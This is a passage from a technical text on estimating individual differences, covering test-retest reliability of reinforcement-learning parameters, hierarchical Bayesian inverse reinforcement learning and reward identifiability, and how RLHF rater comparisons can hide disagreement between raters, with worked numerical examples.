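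The effect is stronger if only one person in ten is steady. With the same narrow distribution, the retest correlation is 0.71, while the squared correlation with the true values is 0.18. That squared correlation would be 0.22 for separate estimates and 0.26 for correctly pooled estimates. A researcher who compared the three methods by their retest correlations would pick the least accurate one.

The average shrinkage factor, which is Arslan's measure of reliability, is a better summary of accuracy. In the original example it is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.50, the correct squared correlation with the truth. But it depends on a good estimate of the between-person variance. With the narrow distribution it would be about 0.07, which is far too low but would not make the estimates look reliable.

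### Separating stability from accuracy

So far, people's true parameters have stayed the same. If they change between sessions, the retest correlation also falls for that reason. Katahira and colleagues express this as a product of three correlations:

retest correlation = stability × accuracy in session 1 × accuracy in session 2.

Stability is the correlation between people's true parameters in the two sessions, and accuracy is the correlation between estimated and true parameters within one session. The model-derived correlation estimates only stability, so it can be high even when every person's estimate is inaccurate.

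In their example, the retest correlation is about 0.3 and stability is about 0.74. If accuracy is the same in both sessions, its square is 0.3/0.74 = 0.41, so accuracy is 0.64. (They give 0.67, probably because they rounded the other figures.) Estimation error therefore lowers the retest correlation more than real change does. If doubling the number of trials halved the error variance, the retest correlation would rise to about 0.43. If the task stayed the same but people didn't change between sessions, it would rise to 0.41.

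The formula requires the errors in the two sessions to be independent, but the errors in pooled estimates are not independent when precision varies. In the earlier example with steady and erratic people, stability is 1 and the retest correlation is 0.68, so the formula gives an accuracy of 0.82, but the true accuracy is 0.71. Separate estimates are therefore safer to use in the formula.

The formula also fits the zero retest correlations in the reward-bias task, since zero stability produces a zero correlation however accurate the estimates are. Pike and colleagues simulated choices from the fitted parameters and tried to recover those parameters. Recovery was only fair for reward sensitivity (a correlation of 0.46) but excellent for the task's other three parameters, so at least two of the parameters with zero reliability were easy to recover in simulation. Too few trials are an unlikely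 explanation for those two. People may really have changed, or the model may describe the task badly, which a simulation from the same model cannot reveal. Pike and colleagues mention that other ways of modelling this task may work better.

A correlation near zero from a joint model can also mean that the data contain almost no information about stability. The prior for such a correlation is usually centred on zero, so the estimate stays there when the data are weak. This seems to have happened with Mkrtchian and colleagues' lapse parameter, which had a model-derived correlation of −0.01 with a 95 per cent interval from −0.65 to 0.68. People hardly differed on this parameter, and the researchers suggest replacing it with a constant.

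### How one session's data leak into the other

As we saw with the Stroop task, a person's two estimates from a joint model share some of their errors, so correlating them can overstate stability. In the example used there, the true parameters have a variance of 1 in each session and a correlation of 0.5, and the error variance is 1. If the mean is zero, the joint model's estimate for the first session is

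0.47 × raw estimate from session 1 + 0.13 × raw estimate from session 2.

The estimate for the second session uses the same weights in reverse, so a lucky win in the first session affects both estimates. The table extends the example to other levels of stability, assuming the model uses the exact population distribution.

| Stability | Retest correlation, separate fits | Retest correlation, joint fit | Squared correlation with the truth, separate fits | Squared correlation with the truth, joint fit |
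| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

When people's parameters are perfectly stable across sessions, the joint model gives each person the same estimate for both sessions. The retest correlation is therefore 1, even though the estimates still miss a third of the variance in true parameters. The accuracy gain comes from using twice as much data, so it would be wrong to present it as the reliability of a single session.

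Waltmann and colleagues tested this by simulating people with a chosen true correlation between sessions. They created 500 datasets of 38 people for simple measures such as the probability of choosing correctly. Separate fits tended to understate the true correlation, and individual estimates from joint fits tended to overstate it. Correlations calculated from the joint model's variances had no obvious bias. For accuracy in their real reversal task, the correlation was 0.42 from separate fits, 0.66 from individual estimates in joint fits, and 0.53 from the joint model's variances.

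They had also excluded two of their 40 participants, who performed at chance level. These two may not have followed the instructions, and they were so far from everyone else that including them could have raised reliability just by increasing the variance between people.

Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023) give an even clearer example in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*. They simulated people whose parameters never changed and fitted both sessions jointly. The retest correlations were above 0.98 for every parameter, but the estimates matched the true values slightly less well than estimates from separate fits did. For the parameter that controls how much people learn about the option they did not choose, the estimates from separate fits were almost unrelated to the true values.

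With real data from the bandit task, fitting the two sessions jointly did not improve the retest correlation. We would expect this if the model's estimate of the correlation between sessions was low, because the model would then make little use of data from one session to estimate parameters in the other.

Mkrtchian and colleagues knew of this problem and avoided correlating individual estimates from their joint model, so the high figures in their last column are not a result of leakage. These figures estimate stability, not the accuracy of each person's estimated learning rate.

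### Did the people change, or was the measurement poor?

Schaaf and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in their main study. They tested 69 people on a two-option bandit task and 47 others on a reversal task, each twice, five weeks apart. They also simulated people with constant parameters doing the same tasks, so that only estimation error and chance could lower the simulated retest correlation. Dividing the real correlation by the simulated one therefore gives a rough estimate of stability, shown in the last column.

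| Task and parameter | Real people | Simulated stable people | Implied stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit, inverse temperature | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Bandit, learning rate for gains | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Bandit, learning rate for losses | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Reversal, inverse temperature | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Reversal, learning rate for gains | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Reversal, learning rate for losses | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

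Schaaf and colleagues conclude that people's learning really changed between sessions. Participants' scores on personality questionnaires correlated at 0.68 to 0.93 over the five weeks, so general carelessness alone does not explain the change. Mood may account for a little of it. In the bandit task, people under more stress tended to learn faster from losses, and happier people more slowly, but neither result appeared in the reversal task. Some people may also have switched strategy, for example by settling on one option and no longer learning. A model with a constant learning rate would describe them badly.

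The table probably makes people look less stable than they were. The simulation based its parameters on estimates from the first session, and if estimation noise had widened the distribution of those estimates, the simulated people would have been too easy to tell apart. Suppose the true variance and the error variance are both 1, but the simulation uses a true variance of 2. Real people who were perfectly stable would have a retest correlation of 1/2, while the simulated people would have one of 2/3. Dividing the first by the second would give the real people a stability of 0.75 instead of 1. An error of this size could not explain a figure like 0.24.

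Other studies also found low retest reliability. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* reports consistency ICCs between 0.11 and 0.51 for measures of exploration in three bandit tasks repeated after six weeks.

Practice is one clear source of real change. In a task where people learn when to press a key and when to hold back, *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* found that average sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first day and three days later, then levelled off. If every person's sensitivity had exactly tripled, the retest correlation would be 1, but the consistency ICC would be only 0.6 because the wider spread in the later session lowers it. A practice session before the first measurement might reduce the problem.

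*Catecholamine precursor modulation of human exploration* compared people's choices with and without a supplement of tyrosine, which the body uses to make dopamine. A joint model gave correlations between the two conditions of 0.59 for deliberate exploration, 0.65 for a tendency to repeat choices and −0.02 for the inverse temperature. The researchers attribute the near-zero correlation to a considerable effect of the supplement. However, if tyrosine had shifted everyone's inverse temperature by the same amount, the correlation would have stayed high. To bring it down to zero, the supplement would have to affect people very differently. If the interval around −0.02 is wide, the true correlation could also be well above zero.

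### What to report, and when a joint model helps

Katahira and colleagues advise researchers to report several measures of reliability so that readers can use whichever suits their purpose. An ICC does not show whether the parameters rose or fell between sessions, so a report should also give the average estimate in each session and a test of the difference.

They also recommend reporting results with and without pooling, and plotting everyone's standard error. If pooling raises the retest correlation a lot and the standard errors fall into distinct groups, unequal precision is a likely reason for the increase. A plot of the estimates can also reveal excessive shrinkage, as it did in the lottery study.

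Joint models are still a good way to estimate stability, provided that researchers take the correlation from the covariance matrix and check its interval. They also need enough information. In Katahira and colleagues' simulated reversal task, the model-derived correlation matched the true one when more than 60 per cent of people had a high inverse temperature, but was too low when fewer did. The reason is unclear. A two-step method, which first estimates each person's learning rate and standard error and then corrects the correlation for noise, did reasonably well when only 20 per cent had a high inverse temperature, but failed when everyone had a low one.

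The same approach can show whether two tasks measure the same thing. Pike and colleagues found an absolute correlation of only 0.23 between people's inverse temperatures in the bandit task and in an exploration task, and this was the strongest correlation between such parameters from different tasks. Estimating the correlation inside a joint model raised it to 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.26 to 0.43. Noise had lowered the first estimate, but even the upper end of the interval is too low for the two parameters to be interchangeable. Longer versions of both tasks would measure each parameter more precisely, but the two would still be different traits.

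## Many demonstrators, one environment: hierarchical Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Many real decisions change the options that come next, unlike the choices in the previous section's bandit tasks. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb, for example, has to make the next decision in the middle of the road. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with such cases, but it adds a difficulty to the problem of estimation noise. Some parts of a person's reward may have no effect on their behaviour, so observing them for longer would not reveal those parts.

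### States, actions and consequences

The standard description is a Markov decision process, which has states s (the situations a person can be in), actions a, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

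The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states and V(s′) is the value of the best action there. The softmax rule then turns these values into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The analyst sees the states and actions, usually assumes T and γ, and tries to infer r. Testing a single candidate reward means solving the whole planning problem, so IRL takes much more computation than fitting a logit.

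### A population of rewards

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built a hierarchical model for several demonstrations in one environment. The demonstrations can come from different people or from one person doing different tasks, since the mathematics is the same. From top to bottom, the model has these layers:

1. A prior over possible populations. Each population has a distribution of rewards and a distribution of consistency.
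2. A reward r_m for each demonstrator m, drawn from the population's distribution of rewards, and an inverse temperature c_m, drawn from a gamma distribution.
3. A policy for each demonstrator, which follows from the softmax rule with the values Q multiplied by c_m.
4. The actions that the analyst observes.

This is the random-coefficient logit again, with Q in place of a weighted sum of attributes. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Dirichlet prior for the rewards, so the rewards of all states are non-negative and sum to 1. This fixes the scale by convention, so someone who cares twice as much about everything gets the same rewards and a larger c.

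Their simplest algorithm computes conditional means from weighted random draws, as in the electricity survey. Each draw starts with a population, followed by a reward and an inverse temperature for every demonstrator. Its weight is the product of the probabilities of all the demonstrators' actions.

The product over demonstrators makes this algorithm inefficient. If one draw in ten fits any given demonstrator, only one in 10²⁰ fits all twenty. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also used a Metropolis-Hastings sampler, which generates each draw from the previous one.

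They tested the model on simulated demonstrators. In one experiment, they divided ten demonstrations in a small chain of states among one, two, five or ten tasks. The model's advantage over simply imitating the demonstrator grew with the number of tasks. In another, each of twenty demonstrators had a different reward and took 50 steps in a randomly generated environment. A model that fitted one reward to everyone could find better policies than the demonstrators' own, and the hierarchical model clearly improved on it. With more demonstrators, the hierarchical model got better and the single-reward model slowly got worse.

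These results show that pooling improves the policies, but they don't show that it recovers the differences in what people want. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf scored each method by how much value its policy lost under the true reward, so a wrong reward gets a perfect score if it leads to the right policy. The second experiment also favoured their method, because they drew its rewards from a hierarchical model like the one they fitted.

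They call the softmax rule awkward and hard to justify. In an alternative model, the analyst first infers which policies could have produced the actions, then calculates how far each policy falls short of the best possible one under each candidate reward. The prior describes how large a shortfall to expect. With long demonstrations, this method needed far fewer samples. A weakness is that every policy is optimal if the reward is the same everywhere, so a constant reward has no shortfall and always remains among the most plausible, whatever people do. The softmax rule with a known c avoids this problem because a constant reward would then predict random choices.

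### A hierarchy for a single expert

A hierarchical model can describe one person rather than a population. Choi and Kim (2014), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a single expert. Their additional layers include a prior on how far the expert's choices are from optimal and a prior on the parameters of the reward prior, which makes the result less dependent on the analyst's initial guess. Any shrinkage in this model pulls the parts of one person's reward towards prior values rather than pulling people towards each other, and the model has no between-person variance to estimate.

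Their paper also shows that the conditional mean of the reward can imply the wrong policy. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The best policy is always to try to move right, and the expert in the data does so in every state. Yet under the conditional mean, the other action is best at the left end, even when the prior is centred on the true reward. With a uniform prior, the conditional mean gives the wrong action in two states.

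This happens because the conditional mean averages over all rewards that remain possible, including many that do not fit the expert's actions perfectly. Choi and Kim prefer the single most probable reward, which gave the right policy in this example. In a study of several people, an estimate of someone's reward can likewise have the smallest average error and still imply behaviour that the person never showed. Simulating choices from each person's estimated reward would reveal the mismatch.

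### Two rewards with the same behaviour

Suppose Dora and Emil each start the day either at home or in a park and choose where to start the next day. Both have γ = 0.9 and σ = 1. Dora gets a reward of 1 for each day she starts in the park. Emil is indifferent to being there, but he loves going and hates leaving.

| Reward for | Staying home | Going to the park | Staying in the park | Leaving the park |
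| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Emil | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 |

For Dora, being in the park is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and being at home is worth 9 because she can go to the park the next day. At home, going to the park is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and staying is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. For Emil, being in the park is worth 0 and being at home is worth 9, but at home, going and staying are worth the same to him as to Dora. In the park, staying beats leaving by 0.9 for both of them. Each therefore takes the better action 71 per cent of the time in both places, so we could not tell them apart even with a million days of data.

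There are infinitely many such rewards. For any function φ of the state, the reward

r(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) − φ(s)

produces the same policy as r. The change subtracts φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the differences between actions stay the same. Computer scientists call this potential-based shaping. Setting φ to 10 in the park and 0 at home turns Dora's reward into Emil's.

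Adding a constant to every option is harmless in a one-off choice. In a sequential problem, the constant can differ between states, and it changes the account of what a person likes. The example has four rewards, but we can learn only two numbers from behaviour, one difference in value per state. With S states and A actions, there are S × A rewards, and S degrees of freedom remain undetermined even with unlimited data and known γ and σ.

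An analyst can remove most of this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. This is true of Dora's reward but not of Emil's. The analyst would then describe Emil as enjoying being in the park, and nothing in his behaviour would contradict that description.

### False agreement and false differences

Suppose an analyst fits a hierarchical model to Dora and Emil. The population distribution treats the four rewards as independent and normal, with means of zero and equal variances. With unlimited data, both people get the same estimate:

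| | Staying home | Going to the park | Staying in the park | Leaving the park |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled estimate for Dora and for Emil | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 | −0.02 |

This reward also produces their behaviour, but neither of them has it. The estimate fits the data in the directions that behaviour reveals and stays at the population mean in the rest. The shrinkage formula gives the same answer, since a direction without data has an infinite error variance E, so λ = V/(V + E) is zero.

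Adding demonstrators does not help. Any mixture of Doras and Emils would make the same choices, so the data cannot identify the population's mean or variance in a silent direction either, and the estimates of both come from the prior. A table of conditional means would show complete agreement. The problem would be visible only in the posterior variance, which in these directions stays as large as the assumed variance between people.

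A model that allows correlations between rewards can even produce differences between people in a part of the reward that their demonstrations don't reveal. If the model is built on the assumption that people who like one thing also like another, and the demonstrations reveal only how much they like the first, differences in that liking will carry over to the second. The data contain no information about that correlation, so these differences are as arbitrary as the agreement was.

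Separate fits have the opposite problem. Suppose a hundred people all have exactly Dora's reward, and the analyst fits each of them by simple gradient ascent, starting from random rewards with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood is flat in the silent directions, so the algorithm never changes the starting values along them. Even with unlimited data, the estimates for these identical people will still have a standard deviation of 1 in each silent direction.

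Testing everyone twice may not expose these false differences. If the software reuses each person's starting values in the second session, for instance because the participant number sets the random seed, the false differences will repeat exactly and the intraclass correlation in a silent direction will be 1. If it gives each person new random starting values instead, the correlation will be about zero, which is a useful warning. An analyst should therefore refit the same data from several starting points before interpreting any differences between people.

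It is also safer to compare quantities that behaviour does identify, such as the difference in value between two actions in the same state. Dora and Emil are the same on this measure, and an analyst needs nothing else to predict what they will do in the same environment.

The pooled estimate is not enough if the environment changes. Suppose the park starts closing at night, so that everyone wakes up at home whatever they chose in the park. Dora now goes to the park on 62 per cent of the days when she is at home, because each visit gives her only one good day. Emil goes on 99 per cent of them, because he gets the pleasure of arriving without having to choose to leave. An analyst relying on the pooled estimate would have predicted the same behaviour for both. But observing both people before and after the change identifies all their rewards up to one constant, which never affects choices in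 a problem like this.

### People who plan or judge differently

Rawat and Rust describe a person's decisions as the result of a reward, a discount factor and beliefs about what actions lead to. If people differ in their discount factors or beliefs but the model gives everyone the same ones, those differences usually appear as differences in reward, because the reward is the only part that can still vary between people.

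Suppose Hana and Ivan can each have coffee now, worth 1 to both, or walk three steps to lunch, worth 2 to both. Hana has a discount factor γ of 0.9, so lunch is worth 2 × 0.9³ = 1.46 to her now, and she walks 61 per cent of the time. Ivan has a discount factor of 0.5, so lunch is worth 0.25 to him now, and he walks 32 per cent of the time. Fitting a model with γ fixed at 0.9 for both will give an estimate of 0.34 for the value of lunch to Ivan, about a sixth of its value to Hana.

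None of the usual statistics would reveal the mistake. A hierarchical model fitted to many people like Hana and Ivan would estimate a large between-person variance in how much they like lunch, and more data would make that estimate more certain. If people's discount factors are stable, the false difference will also be the same next month, so its intraclass correlation will be high.

Moving the lunch to one step away reveals it, because Ivan then walks half the time, while the model predicts 33 per cent. His choices at the two distances determine both unknowns. If R is the value of lunch, then Rγ³ = 0.25 and Rγ = 1, so γ = 0.5 and R = 2.

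Differences in skill cause similar errors. Suppose a pedestrian assigns a value of 1 to the time saved by crossing a road now and −100 to a collision, and the chance of a collision is 2 per cent. A pedestrian who judges this chance correctly crosses 27 per cent of the time. Another pedestrian has the same values but misjudges the speed of the cars, puts the chance at 0.5 per cent, and so crosses 62 per cent of the time. If the model assumes that both know the true risk, it will estimate that the second pedestrian assigns a value of only −25 to a collision. A road-safety campaign based on that estimate would try to frighten people who need help judging speed.

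Several methods try to model these differences, though some make the opposite error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Yao and colleagues (2024) estimated a separate discount factor for each demonstrator and one reward shared by all. The Google Maps researchers (2024) used a ten-step planning horizon instead of an infinite one and predicted routes at least as well, but they used the same horizon for every traveller. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) estimated how expert each demonstrator was.

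*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a common version of the expertise approach, in which everyone has the same reward and people differ only in how noisily they pursue it. More reliable demonstrators then have more influence on the estimated reward. Assuming a shared reward makes sense for people learning to fly a helicopter, who presumably all want to keep it in the air, but it is risky when tastes differ. Suppose most people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, and one person consistently prefers B and chooses A only 20 per cent of the time. If the shared reward ranks A above B, the best-fitting c for this person is zero, which means purely random choice. The model would treat someone with clear but unusual preferences as the least competent demonstrator and ignore their choices.

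That 2026 paper looks for all the rewards under which every demonstrator's behaviour is close enough to optimal, with an allowance for mistakes, rather than choosing one. The resulting set shows how much the data leave undecided. However, a non-empty set is weak evidence that people want the same thing. A constant reward makes all behaviour optimal, so unless the analyst excludes it beforehand, it passes this kind of test however much people disagree.

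### Observing people in different company

An analyst often cannot move the lunch or close the park, but may be able to see the same people with different companions. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to separate what people want for themselves from how much they care about others. In their model, the reward that agent i acts on in a group of n is

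own reward + λᵢ × (average reward of the other n − 1 agents).

Here λᵢ is the agent's altruism, not a shrinkage factor. It is zero for an egoist and negative for someone who likes to see others fail.

In a simplified case, a chef helps a partner who values each delivered plate at 1, and the chef behaves as if a plate were worth 0.8. The chef may enjoy deliveries (an own reward of 0.8 and no altruism), care about the partner (no own reward and an altruism of 0.8), or anything in between. Pooling data from a hundred chefs who all work with such a partner would not help, because each chef would still provide one number for two unknowns. If the same chef also works with someone who values a plate at 0.2, and then behaves as if it were worth 0.4, the altruism must be 0.5 and the chef's own reward 0.3.

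Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version for agents who follow a softmax rule and respond to each other. If each agent appears in two groups, and the groups lead to different enough situations, unlimited data identify each agent's altruism exactly and its own rewards up to a constant. Forming these groups takes only one more agent than a single group contains. They admit that it is hard to check in practice whether the situations differ enough.

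The test used randomly generated games with 512 states, in which three of four simulated agents played at a time. Each method used 200 recorded games of 1,000 steps. These games either all came from one group of three agents or were divided among all four possible groups, so any improvement came from the variety of groups and not from more data. The table shows errors in estimated altruism, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

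| Method | One group | Four groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infer policies first, then rewards | 0.352 | 0.024 |
| Assume the softmax rule throughout | 0.059 | 0.040 |

The method in the first row builds on the alternative model from 2011. It looks for rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a softmax response to the others. Varied groups reduced its error in estimating altruism by more than 90 per cent and its error in estimating the agents' own rewards by about 85 per cent.

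The second row is puzzling because the error was already small with one group, which in theory is not enough. The prior probably supplied the missing information. It pulled all rewards towards zero, and in these games a reward was either 0 or 1. The simulated agents also followed exactly the rule that this method assumes. The method was much less robust with four players at a time.

Using unidentified rewards to help someone can harm them, as an experiment in a simulated kitchen shows. Three chefs, all indifferent or slightly hostile to each other, worked in pairs. The researchers inferred the chefs' rewards and used them to build an artificial partner with a chosen level of altruism. When the estimates came from all three pairs, a more altruistic partner helped the chef almost as much as one given the true rewards. With a rival method that used data from only one pair, raising the partner's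 intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner was pursuing a reward that explained the chef's past behaviour but was not what the chef wanted.

All these agents are simulated, and the model makes the strong assumptions that everyone knows what the others want, is equally altruistic towards all of them, and chooses with the same amount of randomness. If a real chef likes one colleague better than another, the two equations above have three unknowns, and the method would misreport that affection as something else. Still, varied groups provide information about each individual that pooling could not.

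### Pedestrians and drivers

Kim and colleagues studied real people in two video-game-like tasks. In one, 52 participants crossed busy roads on foot with a 30-second time limit, in 85 to 146 rounds each. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. Lee and colleagues had published the highway data in 2024.

For each participant, they fitted adversarial IRL, a standard method that trains two neural networks against each other. One learns a reward that favours the person's actions over the model's, and the other learns a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible. They compared it with a new version that has one reward and four policies per person. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and 12 to 24 for drivers, and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. Another network sets how much weight each policy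 gets in each situation.

The new version predicted people's actions better in rounds it was not fitted to. Its most probable action matched the actual one 65 per cent of the time for pedestrians, up from 55, and 72 per cent for drivers, up from 63. This does not prove that it found the right rewards or planning depths, because a network that imitated people without inferring any reward scored higher, at 69 and 79 per cent. Drivers kept their speed and lane in about 79 per cent of the steps, so always predicting this would also beat the new version for drivers.

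Kim and colleagues tested how consistent the inferred rewards were by correlating two fitted rewards for the same participant across all actions in the situations that participant had faced. Repeated training runs used the same data and differed only in their randomness. The table shows the average correlations.

| Comparison within each participant | Pedestrians | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New version, two runs | 0.80 | 0.87 |
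| Standard version, two runs | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| New version against standard version | 0.75 | 0.86 |

If a fitted reward consists of a stable part and an independent part that changes from run to run, the correlation of 0.80 means that a fifth of the variance comes from the randomness of training. Collecting more rounds from each pedestrian would not necessarily reduce this variance, because some of it may lie in directions where the data cannot correct the starting values. The standard version has a separate component for potential-based shaping, and in one pedestrian run this component typically had 41 per cent as much variance as everything the reward network had learned.

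We can use Spearman's correction for noise, introduced with the Stroop task, to check how much the assumption about planning matters. Dividing 0.75 by √(0.80 × 0.85) gives a corrected correlation of 0.91 for pedestrians, and the same calculation gives about 1 for drivers. The two versions infer nearly the same reward once the run-to-run noise is removed. This is reassuring, but both versions could be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues do not treat the result as the person's true reward and advise against applying it to an environment with different dynamics.

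We also cannot tell from these correlations whether the participants' rewards differ. A person's two rewards will agree if both reflect that person's tastes, but also if both reflect something everyone wants, such as reaching the other side without being hit. The table gives two imaginary populations with the same correlation between runs.

| | People nearly alike | People very different |
| --- | --- | --- |
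| Share of variance common to everyone | 0.75 | 0 |
| Share specific to the person | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Share specific to the training run | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between two runs for one person | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between two people | 0.75 | 0 |
| Reliability of differences between people | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Reliability here is the person-specific share divided by the sum of the person-specific and run-specific shares. Kim and colleagues do not report the correlation between different people's rewards in the same situations, which researchers would need to tell which population is closer to the truth. The common share is probably substantial in their tasks, because all participants played for points under the same scoring rule.

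The pedestrian data would allow a better test. Participants played two 20-minute sessions with a short break between them, so researchers could fit each session separately, with different random seeds. If a person's two fitted rewards resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, the participants differ in some lasting way. They could still differ in planning or skill rather than in what they want.

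Kim and colleagues found that differences between people in planning depth were related to questionnaire scores. Drivers who described themselves as more impulsive shifted more towards deeper planning when a car was close ahead (a correlation of 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for the task score). But this shift was hard to measure. Estimates of it from different training runs on the same data had an average correlation across participants of only 0.20. Kim and colleagues averaged three runs, which by the Spearman-Brown formula would raise the reliability to about 0.43, before accounting for any change in the people themselves.

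Pedestrians whose planning depth varied less with the situation reported more anxiety (correlation −0.30). Kim and colleagues checked this measure by simulating people whose mix of depths was the same in every situation, so that the true variation was zero. The estimated variation was still more than half of that in the original models, and its correlation with anxiety was −0.24. Anxious participants may therefore differ in how far ahead they plan overall, without adapting any less to the traffic.

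## Raters of language-model answers: few comparisons per person

The pedestrians and drivers in the last section each made a long series of decisions, but many of the people whose ratings shape a language model's behaviour make only a handful. For each rating, they read a prompt and two answers and choose the answer they think is better. With so little data per person, a hierarchical model may be unable to separate real differences from noise.

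### From clicks to a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers train a second model to predict which answers people like. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the usual procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give every answer a score r. The logit rule, which machine-learning researchers call the Bradley-Terry model when there are two options, links the scores to the clicks:

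P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Training finds the scores that make the observed clicks most probable. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

If 60 per cent of ratings favour answer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, whatever caused the split. In theory, training the language model on these scores then multiplies its odds of producing A instead of B by exp(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a model that used to produce the two answers equally often will produce A 98 per cent of the time. This does little harm if everyone slightly prefers A, but if 40 per cent of people firmly prefer B, they will almost never get the answer they want. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut with no separate reward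 model, has the same effect because it relies on the same formula.

Most datasets can't show whether such a minority exists. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that large datasets often leave out who gave each rating or contain too few comparisons per rater. Chat services also collect comparisons by occasionally showing a user two answers, but users write their own prompts, and Cai and Li (2025) note in *Users as Annotators* that a service cannot require them to judge anything twice. Some datasets have several votes on each pair of answers, including the four that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) used in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Split votes show that raters disagree, but not whether a rater would make the same choice again.

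### Two explanations for the same 60 per cent

Suppose again that 60 per cent of ratings favour A. It may be that 60 per cent of raters always prefer A and 40 per cent always prefer B, or that every rater picks A with probability 0.6. If each rater answers once, both populations produce the same data, however many raters there are.

Suppose each rater answers the same question twice, and the two answers are independent given the rater's preference. Self-agreement, the share of raters who give the same answer both times, is then 100 per cent in the divided population and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent in the uniform population.

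Self-agreement leads directly to the intraclass correlation. Let pᵢ be the probability that rater i picks A on any one occasion, with mean p and variance V across raters. If we score a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the total variance of the choices is p(1 − p), so

ICC = V / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, the total variance is 0.24. V is also 0.24 in the divided population, so the ICC is 1. In the uniform population, V and the ICC are both zero.

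Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a convenient relation in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* Two different raters disagree more often than one rater asked twice, and the gap between the two rates is exactly 2V. (They write it as τ/2, where τ is 4V because they score choices as +1 and −1.) Different raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so dividing the gap by this probability gives

ICC = 1 − self-disagreement / disagreement between raters.

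Here two different raters disagree 48 per cent of the time. If raters disagreed with themselves 24 per cent of the time, the ICC would be 0.5.

With one rating per person, every possible V fits the data equally well, so a hierarchical model does not solve the problem. For a rater who picked A, the conditional mean of pᵢ is 0.6 + 0.4 × ICC, which is 0.6 if the prior implies an ICC of 0, 0.8 if it implies 0.5, and 1 if it implies 1. The software will still produce an estimate for each rater, but the prior alone determines how far that estimate lies from the average.

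Learning how much raters differ takes far less data than learning what each of them wants. If the ICC is near zero, asking 100 raters the same question twice is enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.1. But if the ICC is 0.17, measuring one rater's pᵢ with a reliability of 0.8 would take 20 independent answers from that rater to the same question.

We can estimate a rater's preferences without asking the same question twice. Someone who picks the shorter answer in eleven of twelve unrelated comparisons probably likes short answers. The electricity survey also relied on similarities among each household's choices. This approach requires a record of who gave each rating and a model that includes the attribute people care about.

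Independence between the two answers is the weakest assumption. Suppose every rater picks A with probability 0.6, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Self-agreement then rises from 52 to 76 per cent, and the ICC appears to be 0.5 even though all raters have the same preferences. Longer intervals between the ratings would help. Researchers should also shuffle the positions of the answers, so that someone who always clicks on the left appears to choose at random instead of agreeing with themselves perfectly.

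### Raters with no preference

A forced choice can also hide indifference. Suppose 20 per cent of raters prefer A, and the other 80 per cent see no difference and click at random. A then gets 20 + 40 = 60 per cent of the ratings, as before. The table compares four populations, and its last column shows how many raters would use a "no preference" button.

| Population | Ratings for A | Self-agreement | ICC | No preference |
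| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 60% | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 60% | 52% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% are indifferent | 60% | 60% | 0.17 | 80% |
| Half pick A with probability 0.8, half with probability 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 0.17 | 0% |

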